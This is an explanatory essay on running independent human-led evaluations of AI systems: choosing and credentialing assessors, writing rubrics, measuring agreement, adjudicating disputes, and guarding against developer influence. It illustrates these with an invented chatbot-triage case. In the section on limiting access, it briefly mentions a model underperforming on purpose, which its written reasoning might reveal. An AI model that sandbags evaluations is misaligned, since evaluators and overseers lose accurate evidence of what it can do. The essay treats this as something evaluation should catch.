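# Independent human-led evaluation of AI systems: qualified assessors, rubrics, agreement and adjudication

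## What a human-led evaluation is and how one runs

In an independent human-led evaluation, qualified people read what an AI system has produced and judge it against a written policy. The organisation that runs the evaluation did not build the system and does not answer to those who did. It publishes a finding about one version of the system, along with the scores and decisions behind that finding.

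Human-led evaluation is for questions that have no answer key. Software can check whether a chatbot gave the right date for a treaty, but judging whether a reply to someone with chest pain was safe takes a person who knows the possible causes of chest pain.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people on how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations, and collected 960 responses. Three physicians had independently set the right level of urgency for each case, from "monitor at home" up to "go to the emergency department". Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52 percent) told the patient to get seen within a day or two instead. The researchers published which cases produced that figure,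 and readers need this detail to weigh it properly. All 64 responses came from two clinical scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke, the tool never made this mistake.

### An invented example, and the terms it needs

Suppose a health-information chatbot has given 200 answers to users who described signs of a possible emergency. One clause of its policy requires it to tell such users to seek urgent care. An evaluating body hires two licensed nurses, and each nurse scores every answer pass or fail against that clause. The pass mark is 80 percent, so the chatbot needs 160 passes.

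Each nurse is an *assessor*, a person who scores the system's outputs, and the nursing licence is a *credential*, a qualification that an outsider can check. An *item* is one output with its context, here the answer and the user's message, since the same answer may suit heartburn and be dangerous for a heart attack. The *rubric* is the document the nurses score by, and it contains the criteria, the scales and the rules for applying them. A *criterion* is one line of the rubric and covers one question about an item. An *anchor* is a description or example that fixes what a given score means, such as a sample reply that only just passes.

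*Inter-rater agreement* is how often the two nurses give the same scores to the same items when they work separately. Two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance, so evaluators also calculate *chance-corrected agreement*, which adjusts for this. An answer that one nurse passes and the other fails is a *disputed item*. *Adjudication* is the set procedure for examining a disputed item and deciding it with reasons. The *reference label* is the final score, whether the nurses agreed on it or an adjudicator decided it. The *evidence report* links each conclusion to the chatbot version, rubric version, scores and decisions that support it.

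The clause in this example catches only one kind of error. A chatbot that sent every user with a stubbed toe to the emergency department would never break it. Such over-referral is fairly common in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was more urgent than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by one level. A score of 80 percent here would show that a chatbot sends people to urgent care when they may need it, but not whether it can distinguish them from people who don't.

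### Other ways to test a system

Developers test their own AI systems, researchers collect ratings from crowds, and software scores answers against a key or with the help of another model. Forum AI sells expert evaluation for a monthly fee as an alternative to these methods, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). The company therefore benefits when customers think poorly of the other methods, but its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* describes their abilities fairly generously.

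A developer's own tests are the quickest way to notice that an update has broken something that used to work, and they are indispensable for product development. They are weaker as evidence for outsiders because the organisation that built the system also chooses the test, the threshold and which results to disclose. This is a conflict of interest even when everyone acts in good faith.

Crowd rating uses many people without special training. It is cheap, it scales, and it is the right choice for some questions, such as whether lay readers can follow an answer. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one study of medical text that used an online marketplace for small tasks to get 2,995 sentences rated seven times each. Problems arise when a criterion depends on background that the rater lacks. For *Evaluating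 AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a coauthor who had not worked with the people consulted for the rubrics tried to apply them to images. Agreement with a second annotator varied a good deal between objects and was particularly low, at 0.64, for the guide cane. Better wording might have prevented some of the disagreements, but others arose because the rubric omitted something that its designer knew and the newcomer did not.

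Fixed-answer benchmarks are standard sets of questions with known answers, which software can mark. They are repeatable and make it easy to compare systems. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated testing, separates multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones, where many responses could be correct and testers often need a rubric. Ramaswamy and colleagues turned an open question into a closed one by prompting ChatGPT Health to choose one of four lettered urgency levels, so that only the letters had to be compared. They acknowledge that this excluded the hedged, "if this, then that" advice a real user might have received. The two nurses in the invented example have to read that kind of advice and decide whether it amounts to telling someone to seek urgent care.

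An automated judge is a language model that scores items in place of a person. Its main appeal is that it can score large volumes of material. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* estimates that one model's answers to 40 clinical cases can run to 400 or 500 pages. At that length, comparing four models would mean up to 2,000 pages for readers versed in three specialties, which few panels could get through. But each use of an automated judge leaves open whether it scores as a qualified person would, and checking that requires scores from a human-led evaluation for comparison.

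### The steps in order

Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies and used them to develop QUEST, a procedure for human evaluation in health care. Most of its steps also apply to other fields.

An evaluation starts with a written claim about the system. Before scoring begins, the team writes down what the system is for, which tasks it performs, whom it affects and what would count as success. The team also sets the pass mark at this stage, because setting it after seeing the scores would let them choose the result. Tam and colleagues want a separate plan for each use, even when one model serves several. In the invented example, the claim concerns answers to people with signs of an emergency, so a good result would not show whether the chatbot gives good advice on diets.

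The evaluating body then needs access to the system that real users get, and it has to record which one it tested. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, a study of how psychiatrists rate chatbot answers, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) used four language models through their ordinary interfaces on default settings and recorded the exact variants. Who picks the items also matters, because 200 answers that the developer selected would support a much smaller claim than 200 that the evaluating body collected itself.

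For clinical uses, QUEST suggests at least 130 items and six assessors. The figure of 130 comes from the upper range of what earlier studies used, not from a calculation of the precision a given claim needs. Measuring agreement requires at least two assessors, the number in the invented example. The guiding idea in choosing assessors is that they should resemble the people who will rely on the output. In a hypothetical hospital project that Tam and colleagues use as an illustration, a model summarises emergency-room notes, and the panel consists of four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist.

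The same illustration has a sensible routine for developing the rubric. A committee drafts it, trains the assessors for two hours and has them score ten outputs. The assessors discuss where their scores differed, and the committee revises the rubric. The seven assessors then do the real scoring, which takes two weeks. Practice scoring followed by discussion is called a *calibration session*. Jafari and colleagues held a 90-minute session using examples from outside the test set.

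In the real scoring, each assessor sees the item and the rubric but not the other assessors' scores. If the evaluation compares several systems, or a system with human writers, it should also hide the source of each item from the assessors. Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies, of which 41 reported hiding the source and 80 did not report whether they had.

After scoring, the evaluating body measures agreement and reviews the disputed items. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how Forum AI, where they work, does this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. A senior expert decides each disputed item, and the team looks for patterns among the disputes, because repeated trouble with one criterion usually means that its wording is at fault. If the experts differ on something deeper than wording, a larger group considers the item and decides by majority vote if necessary. In QUEST,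 the team revises the guidelines, retrains the assessors and has them score again until agreement reaches a target. Assessors who rescore items they have just discussed will agree more, whatever the quality of the rubric, so the first-round figure is the one to keep and publish.

The body then writes the evidence report and later repeats the evaluation. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health at a single point in time and warn that its behaviour may change with updates. A new policy clause or a revised rubric would also make an old result outdated. To keep successive rounds comparable, Goldfarb and colleagues aim to hold about 65 percent of their test prompts fixed and refresh the rest. They lock the fixed prompts before each run and do not publish the test sets, so that developers cannot tune their systems to the questions. This precaution is reasonable, but it also means that outsiders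 cannot check the choice of questions.

### Scores first, discussion afterwards

Two nurses score 200 answers in separate rooms instead of talking through the hard ones and agreeing on a score. The best evidence for scoring separately comes from grant review. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health, divided them into four panels and had the panels judge applications from the same pool. After discussion, the members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with other panels.

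Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement between reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. Much of the change in scores accompanied discussion of the scores themselves, in which reviewers remarked on how harsh or generous a number was. Each panel seems to have developed its own idea of an "outstanding" application.

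The 0.67 alone made these panels look more reliable than they were. The researchers could tell because they had several panels to compare, and because the assigned reviewers had written down preliminary scores before any discussion. An evaluation that lets its assessors confer before scoring has no such record, and with a single panel there is nothing else to check against. Grant applications are longer and vaguer than chatbot answers, and a pass-or-fail question leaves less room for drift than the nine-point scale those reviewers used. I therefore expect the effect to be smaller for the two nurses, but there is no reason to think it would vanish.

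Calibration sessions are different because assessors discuss only practice items and the meaning of the rubric. They can still settle on an interpretation of a criterion that only their group knows. To prevent this, they should write what they decide into the rubric, where a second team could find it.

### Why one expert is not enough

A cheaper evaluation would engage one excellent assessor and skip agreement and adjudication altogether. The difficulty is that any score mixes two things:

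score = quality of the answer + leniency of the assessor + chance variation

Over many items, the chance variation roughly averages out, which leaves the average quality of the answers plus the assessor's leniency. With only one assessor, scoring more items can't separate the two. A strict assessor scoring good answers can produce exactly the same average as a lenient assessor scoring mediocre ones.

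The study by Jafari and colleagues shows how large the second term can be. After the same calibration session, three certified psychiatrists scored the same 360 chatbot answers on five-point scales, and their averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. The chatbots would have looked about half a point better if the researchers had engaged only the first psychiatrist instead of only the third. On one criterion, whether the answer was clear about the limits of an AI, the gap between those two was 1.69 points, so a reader could not correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, had grant reviewers evaluate mock critiques of proposals and similarly found that a reviewer's general leniency predicted the scores.

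Very small panels are nonetheless common. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and counted 22 that used only one or two evaluators. The limitation that the 71 studies reported most often was the subjectivity of the evaluators.

Adding a second assessor reveals the problem. If one nurse passes many more of the 200 answers than the other, the difference must come from how they judged the answers, because both read the same ones. The difference does not show which nurse applied the clause correctly, so someone has to check the disputed answers against the policy.

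## What makes an evaluation independent

An evaluation's independence depends on who scores the answers, but also on who pays, who picks the questions, which system the evaluating body gets to test, who writes the rubric and who decides whether the findings are published. A developer that controls any of these other factors can influence the result without changing the assessors' scores. For example, two nurses can score a chatbot's answers carefully and still produce a misleading result if its developer chose the 200 answers they read.

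### Influence without altered scores

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline the money. This rule removes the direct financial incentive to report a favorable result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still want to please the developer. The developer also chooses whom to hire. If it knew which assessors were more lenient, it could get a better result by hiring them.

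The choice of questions can matter even more. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the chatbot passes on 90 percent of users with plain symptoms, such as crushing chest pain, and on 50 percent of users who describe something vaguer. With 120 plain cases and 80 vague ones, it fails:

0.9 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = 148 passes, or 74 percent

Swap 40 of the vague cases for plain ones, and it clears the 80 percent mark:

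0.9 × 160 + 0.5 × 40 = 164 passes, or 82 percent

The nurses score honestly both times. The developer could also get this effect without picking answers one by one. It could exclude conversations in which the user gave too little detail, which would sound like routine data cleaning.

The third way a developer can control an evaluation is by limiting access. It can provide a version that differs from the public one, allow too little time, or withhold material that would explain a bad answer. OpenAI has given some outside testers early versions of its models and versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, which may be the only place to spot a model underperforming on purpose. An evaluation of the health chatbot needs much less access, because the evaluating body can open accounts and test the public version as any user would.

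Whoever controls the rubric decides what counts as success. If the developer persuades the evaluating body that a reply passes whenever it mentions urgent care, then a reply that buries the warning in its last line passes too, and both nurses will be right to pass it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a real example from US border control. The Department of Homeland Security reported on a system that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats. The system beat its target on every measure, including uptime, the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers denied boarding, but no measure covered its accuracy or its false alarms. An agency can also loosen a target after missing it. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days in 2023, took 218, and set its target for 2025 at 215.

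Control over publication is harder to notice, because published reports don't show whether others were suppressed. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require assessors to get its written approval before publishing research. The excerpts also treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published after such a review. Readers have no count of any reports that OpenAI turned down.

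A little probability shows why that count matters. Suppose the chatbot's true pass rate is 77 percent, just short of the mark. A single evaluation on 200 randomly drawn questions would still have about an 18 percent chance of reaching 160 passes by luck. If the developer commissions five such evaluations, each with fresh questions, and lets only the best one appear, its chance of having a pass to show is

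1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 63 percent

### Checking the developer's tests or running new ones

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, sorts third-party assessments by how they relate to the developer's own tests. These types of assessment support quite different claims. In a *confirmatory assessment*, the outsider examines the evaluation the developer has already done. In a *robustness assessment*, the outsider tests the developer's safety claims using different methods the outsider chooses. In *supplementation*, the outsider contributes expertise or labour to the developer's internal testing.

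| Arrangement | What the outsider does | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication (confirmatory) | Reruns the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring | The reported numbers are real | Whether the tests measure the right thing |
| Methodology review (confirmatory) | Examines the test design and scoring rules | The design suits the claim | Mistakes in running the tests |
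| Holistic review (confirmatory) | Follows the argument from test results to safety conclusion | The conclusion follows from the evidence presented | Whether the system in use matches its documents |
| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Tests the system by its own methods | The claim holds up under a second method | Risks that neither method covers |
| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Tries to break the safeguards | The safeguards withstood these attacks | Attacks that nobody tried |
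| Supplementation | Helps the developer test | The developer drew on relevant expertise | Whether an outsider would reach the same conclusion |

The two nurses are doing an open-ended assessment if the evaluating body picked the questions and wrote the rubric. If they instead rescored the developer's 200 answers using the developer's rubric, a matching result would confirm the developer's number but give no information about the questions the developer left out.

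The Forum's categories describe methods better than they describe independence. The Forum accepts that a developer's own staff can carry out an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the internal testing teams. These staff may well catch things their colleagues missed, but they work for the company whose product they test, so outsiders have no more reason to trust their findings than any other internal result.

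OpenAI chose a confirmatory review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) it released for anyone to download. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could make gpt-oss dangerously skilled in biology or cyberattacks. It did the retraining itself, then shared the outputs and the details of its procedure with outside assessors. Over several weeks they recommended improvements, some of which changed the final procedure. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. It argued that new independent tests would probably have revealed little about the worst case, because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and skills to retrain a model on this scale.

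That is a fair reason, and readers could check the list of rejected recommendations. Still, the review supports a narrower claim than a fresh test would, which is that informed outsiders examined the method and OpenAI responded to them. It remains unknown whether another team with its own ideas could have pushed the model further. The release has removed part of the obstacle, since any team with enough computing power can now try without asking OpenAI.

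OpenAI's expert panels are more like the two nurses, but less independent. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, the company invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refused nothing. The specialists then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They made the judgements, but OpenAI chose the panel and used the scores as one input to its own release decision. In the Forum's terms, this is supplementation. It is good evidence that the company consulted experts, but much weaker evidence that independent experts would have approved the release.

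### Contracts that forbid testing

Some contracts bar customers from evaluating an AI product. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent, unnamed law school that was about to become one of the first academic customers for a new AI platform, under a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school nearly signed even though it had experts in AI governance on its faculty and a standing committee on AI. Last-minute negotiations removed the restriction. Ho and colleagues suspect that the school had more leverage than it realised, or that the clause was boilerplate. One case doesn't show how common such clauses are, but if this one was boilerplate, other customers probably received it too.

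Ho and colleagues want the US Congress and the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, to make "no testing" and "no benchmarking" clauses unenforceable in contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. They point out that federal rules already void certain indemnity and nondisclosure terms. The Office's current guidance does some of this by requiring agencies' AI contracts to support regular independent evaluation and forbidding terms that stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test results internally. Ho and colleagues would treat the agency's outside evaluators as "internal" for this purpose. They recommend that private buyers refuse clauses against testing or benchmarking, which works best for customers the vendor is keen to win.

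Evaluators with no contract run a different risk. If they open ordinary accounts and describe invented heart attacks to a chatbot, they may be breaking the terms of service, and the developer could close the accounts or sue. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers called for *safe harbours*, meaning legal and technical protection for outside evaluators. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council noted that existing law covers security testing of software, and argued that it should explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs too. On his reading, testing a chatbot for security holes may be legally safer than checking its advice on chest pain. Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, named the lack of protection against retaliation as one of the barriers auditors face.

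An evaluating body often has to choose between a contract with the developer and an ordinary user account. A contract can provide deep access but can also include a clause requiring the developer's approval before publication. An ordinary account gives shallow access but more freedom to publish, for as long as the developer tolerates it. The ordinary account is usually the better choice for evaluating how good a system's answers are.

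### What companies have agreed to do

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight under which the companies should have internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

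A deadline followed in December. In a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". The pledges remain voluntary. The deadline applies only to hiring, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date to finish.

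The commitments that Stan lists set no qualifications for auditors. They also don't require human assessors to judge the models' output, or any measure of agreement between assessors. The auditor's task is to assess controls, so a company could probably satisfy the accord with a confirmatory review in which nobody reads any of the models' answers to users. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

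The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Under certain conditions, the code also gives outside evaluators a modest safe harbour by barring signatories from retaliating against those who test in good faith and publish what they find.

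To be qualified under the code, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk concerned, experience in evaluating models and proper security arrangements. Evaluators largely choose their own methods and could run only automated tests. The code does not require that people with credentials score outputs or that anyone report inter-rater agreement. Both schemes concentrate on large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and neither was written to catch failures such as a chatbot telling someone with a heart attack to delay seeking care.

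### The case for self-evaluation

Developers have good arguments for testing their own systems. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, draws on public comments about AI accountability. It notes that developers have access to material that outsiders lack, and that internal methods were more mature than external ones at the time. The Frontier Model Forum similarly cites internal teams' deep knowledge of their systems. A team that remembers a chatbot's earlier problems with diabetic users knows where to look for more.

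A developer also has the advantage of speed, because it can test a new version on the day it is ready, while an outside body first has to arrange access and assemble its assessors. By the time the outside body reports, the developer may have replaced the version that was tested. Outside bodies can shorten this delay by keeping a rubric and a panel of assessors ready between rounds, but they are unlikely to eliminate it.

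Some comments to NTIA warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. This is plausible. Staff can write more bluntly about failures when the results stay private, but then hospitals, regulators and everyone else who has to decide whether to rely on the system don't see those failures.

NTIA concluded that self-assessment and independent evaluation are both important, and that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough. A company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would, and other industries have found independent checks necessary. The two work together reasonably well in practice, because internal tests can give outside evaluators a starting point. A developer that wants the public to believe its chatbot is safe in an emergency needs evidence from outside the company.

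### When the evaluator has something to sell

Paid evaluators have commercial interests that can pull in opposite directions. An evaluator that depends on developers for work gains by pleasing them, while one that sells evaluations more widely, like Forum AI, gains when people worry about untested AI. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece, Desai (2026) criticizes what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the White House accord. The criticism may be entirely sound, but Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit if companies had to buy more of them.

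Fortune disclosed in a note that Schellman provides the services under discussion. Such disclosure takes little effort, and every evaluation should include it. Readers who see it know to be careful, but they can't tell from it how far to discount the findings, and the incentive remains.

A fixed fee, agreed before scoring and paid whatever the result, changes the evaluator's incentive for the current job, but the evaluator can still hope to be hired again. Rotation addresses this by limiting how many times in a row one evaluator can assess the same developer. However, each new evaluator has to learn the system from scratch, and rotation requires enough evaluators to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can yet do rigorous assessments of the most advanced models.

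Publication rights help prevent developers from suppressing reports. They work much better if the evaluating body announces each evaluation before scoring starts, because readers will then notice when a report is missing. A developer who commissioned five evaluations would have to explain why only one report was published.

The best evidence on these remedies comes from a study of pollution control by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013). Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat already had third-party auditors, but the plants chose and paid them. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more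 truthfully, and their plants then cut pollution. Ho and colleagues cite the study for the claim that independent third-party audits are more truthful, but both groups of auditors were third parties, and the difference was in how they were chosen, paid and checked.

The auditors were already third parties, and that had not been enough. The reforms were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Smoke is also easier to check than medical advice, because a second instrument can measure the same chimney, while a second panel of nurses may disagree among themselves. Even so, the result suggests that someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator, which none of the four remedies above requires.

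That requires money from somewhere else. Ho and colleagues propose a fund for AI evaluation and an independent institution modelled on MDRC, a nonprofit that the Ford Foundation and federal agencies supported in the 1970s to test social programmes. Public money has weaknesses too. For example, the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences no longer exists, although it had completed more than 120 evaluations since 2015.

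Until such a fund exists, the evaluating body in the invented example will probably have to take the developer's money, but it can write most of the other protections into the contract. The developer pays a fixed fee before the nurses begin. The evaluating body announces the evaluation, collects the 200 answers through ordinary accounts and writes the rubric itself. The developer may comment on the rubric before scoring starts, and the body publishes those comments. The developer has two weeks to point out factual errors in the draft report but cannot stop publication.

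## Choosing and qualifying assessors

After signing its contract, the evaluating body in the invented example can look for two nurses. It will ask for a nursing licence, which is easy to check, but a licence alone doesn't show that someone will judge a chatbot's answers well. In their rules for certifying people, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC distinguish a *qualification*, defined as "demonstrated education, training or work experience", from *competence*, the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results" (ISO/IEC, 2026). Here the intended result is a correct score, which few nurses have had to produce.

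### What a credential can show

An evaluating body wants to know whether candidates understand the subject, whether they can judge AI outputs, and whether they answer to anyone for their conduct. A nursing licence is good evidence of subject knowledge, some evidence of accountability, and very little evidence of skill at judging AI outputs.

To check a licence, the evaluating body looks the candidate up in the licensing authority's register instead of accepting a scanned certificate. It confirms that the entry belongs to the right person, that the licence is current and that the authority has not restricted it. It also saves a dated copy, because a licence can lapse between rounds. This check is limited because a licence covers a whole profession. A nurse who has spent fifteen years in a skin clinic may have the same entry as one who works in an emergency department, but only the emergency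 nurse sees heart attacks regularly. The body therefore also needs a work history, which it should confirm with employers.

Experts in a subject can still be poor at weighing what an AI tells them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists received an AI's predictions. Their performance did not improve on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as unrelated to the information they already had. Using AI advice is a different task from scoring an AI's answers, but both require the expert to judge how good the AI's output is.

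The evaluating body can test candidates directly by having them score practice items whose correct scores it has already settled. The test has to be fairly long. If the pass mark is 80 percent, a candidate who would score 70 percent of items correctly in the long run has a 38 percent chance of passing a ten-item test by luck, but only about an 11 percent chance on a forty-item test. About half of the practice answers should deserve to fail. If 32 of the 40 deserve a pass, a candidate who passes every answer without reading it scores 80 percent. The body should also count wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers separately.

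A longer test doesn't help if the answer key is wrong or one-sided. Practice items measure agreement with whoever wrote the key, so a body that hires only the top scorers may assemble a panel that shares that writer's blind spots. Its members will then agree with one another, and readers may mistake this agreement for accuracy.

Accountability is harder to test in advance. A licensed nurse answers to a regulator that can suspend the licence, but the regulator may take no interest in careless scoring of chatbot answers. Historians and journalists have no such licence. The usual substitute is to publish the assessors' names, so that careless or biased work does some harm to their reputation among colleagues. This fails if the report lists the panel without showing who gave which scores, because nobody can trace a bad score to a person.

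### Credentials for auditing AI

Several newer credentials with "AI" in the title mostly test the ability to audit an organisation that builds or uses AI, so they may not fill the gap that a nursing licence leaves.

ISACA, a professional association for information technology auditors, offers a certification called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Its *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Exam Candidate Guide* (2025) describes an exam of 90 multiple-choice questions, with about 30 on governance and risk, 41 on AI operations, and 19 on audit tools and techniques. The outline includes sampling, evidence collection and the supervision of AI outputs, which would help someone design an evaluation. But each question has four options and one best answer, so the exam doesn't test whether candidates can score a long, hedged reply.

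Candidates for ISACA's AI auditing certification don't need to know medicine, law or any other field in which an AI might give advice. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* lists the designations that make someone eligible to apply, all of which are in auditing or accountancy. The certification provides some accountability, since ISACA can investigate holders who breach its code of ethics and revoke their certification.

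ISO/IEC 17024, the source of the definitions above, covers matters such as impartiality, examinations and appeals at organisations that certify people. The third edition came out in March 2026 and added requirements for using AI in the certification process. IAS's *Transition Policy for International Standard ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026) gives accredited certifiers 36 months to adopt it. Accreditation is evidence that a certifier runs its exams properly, but an exam may still cover the wrong subject for a given evaluation. ISACA's 2025 guide lists four of its certifications as accredited under the previous edition, and AAIA is not among them.

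ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to firms that audit *AI management systems*, the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says the standard includes competence criteria for each role in such an audit. Esther Mallowah, who heads technology policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, stresses in its *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* that the standard covers "a very specific audit" and not AI auditing in general. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* certifies individuals to lead these audits. An auditor might find that a developer has a sound procedure for handling complaints about medical advice, yet never check whether the advice was right.

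| Credential or standard | Applies to | What it tests | What it leaves open in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing licence | A nurse | Knowledge of nursing | Skill at scoring chatbot answers |
| AAIA | An auditor or accountant | Knowledge of AI governance, operations and audit methods | Whether the holder can recognise a medical emergency |
| PECB Lead Auditor | An auditor | Competence to audit an AI management system | Whether the holder can recognise a medical emergency |
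| ISO/IEC 42006 | An audit firm | Competence and impartiality in auditing AI management systems | Whether any particular answer is safe |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | An organisation that certifies people | Sound and impartial certification procedures | Whether the certified skill is the one the evaluation needs |

The scoring is a job for nurses, but an AI auditor could still help the evaluating body, for instance by checking how it sampled the 200 answers and kept its records.

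### When to trust an expert's judgment

Even a nurse with the right licence and a good practice score will judge some things better than others. Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions serve them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) explored their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected to what is happening or what comes next, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

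Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they look for infections. Kahneman and Klein describe research on nurses who could spot a life-threatening infection in an infant before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

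Long-term political forecasting fails the test. In a fifteen-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experienced, highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the difficulty of the task, concluding that large historical developments are too complex to predict.

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Assessors who get feedback only from colleagues with the same habits have a milder version of this problem, because those colleagues may confirm their mistakes.

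The two nurses in the invented example have to make both reliable and unreliable kinds of judgment. They have to recognise that a user's symptoms could mean a heart attack, which emergency nurses learn to do well because they often find out within hours what was wrong. They also have to decide whether a frightened reader would take "it may be worth getting this checked soon" as an instruction to go now. Nurses rarely find out what strangers do after reading a text, so they have had little chance to become good at this.

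Kahneman and Klein call such patchiness *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule. They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among professions with real expertise and among those that performed poorly, depending on the activity. A more senior nurse would probably not solve the wording problem, so the evaluating body would do better to define borderline phrases in the rubric, perhaps after asking lay readers what they would do.

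The nurses' confidence won't show which of their judgments are good. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a mistaken one, and that weak evidence can make people very confident when it is consistent. An evaluating body can record confidence to find items worth discussing, but it should not give a confident assessor's scores more weight.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that important tasks in fields such as intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but this depends heavily on the task. Shanteau's review listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the professions that perform poorly, and Kahneman and Klein note that analysts get delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgments. However, the conditions concern intuition, and an assessor with a rubric can work slowly and look things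 up. A foreign-policy expert can also notice when a chatbot presents a guess as a fact, even if the expert can't predict how a war will end.

### How Forum AI picks its experts

Forum AI evaluates answers about politics and breaking news, for which no professional licence exists. Before joining a panel, candidates work through practice cases, some already scored and some ambiguous. Goldfarb and colleagues explain that these exercises test how carefully candidates reason, not whether they reach the company's own answers. This is a good way to avoid hiring people because they agree with the company. The drawback is that someone at Forum AI has to decide what careful reasoning looks like, without a set of correct answers to check that decision against.

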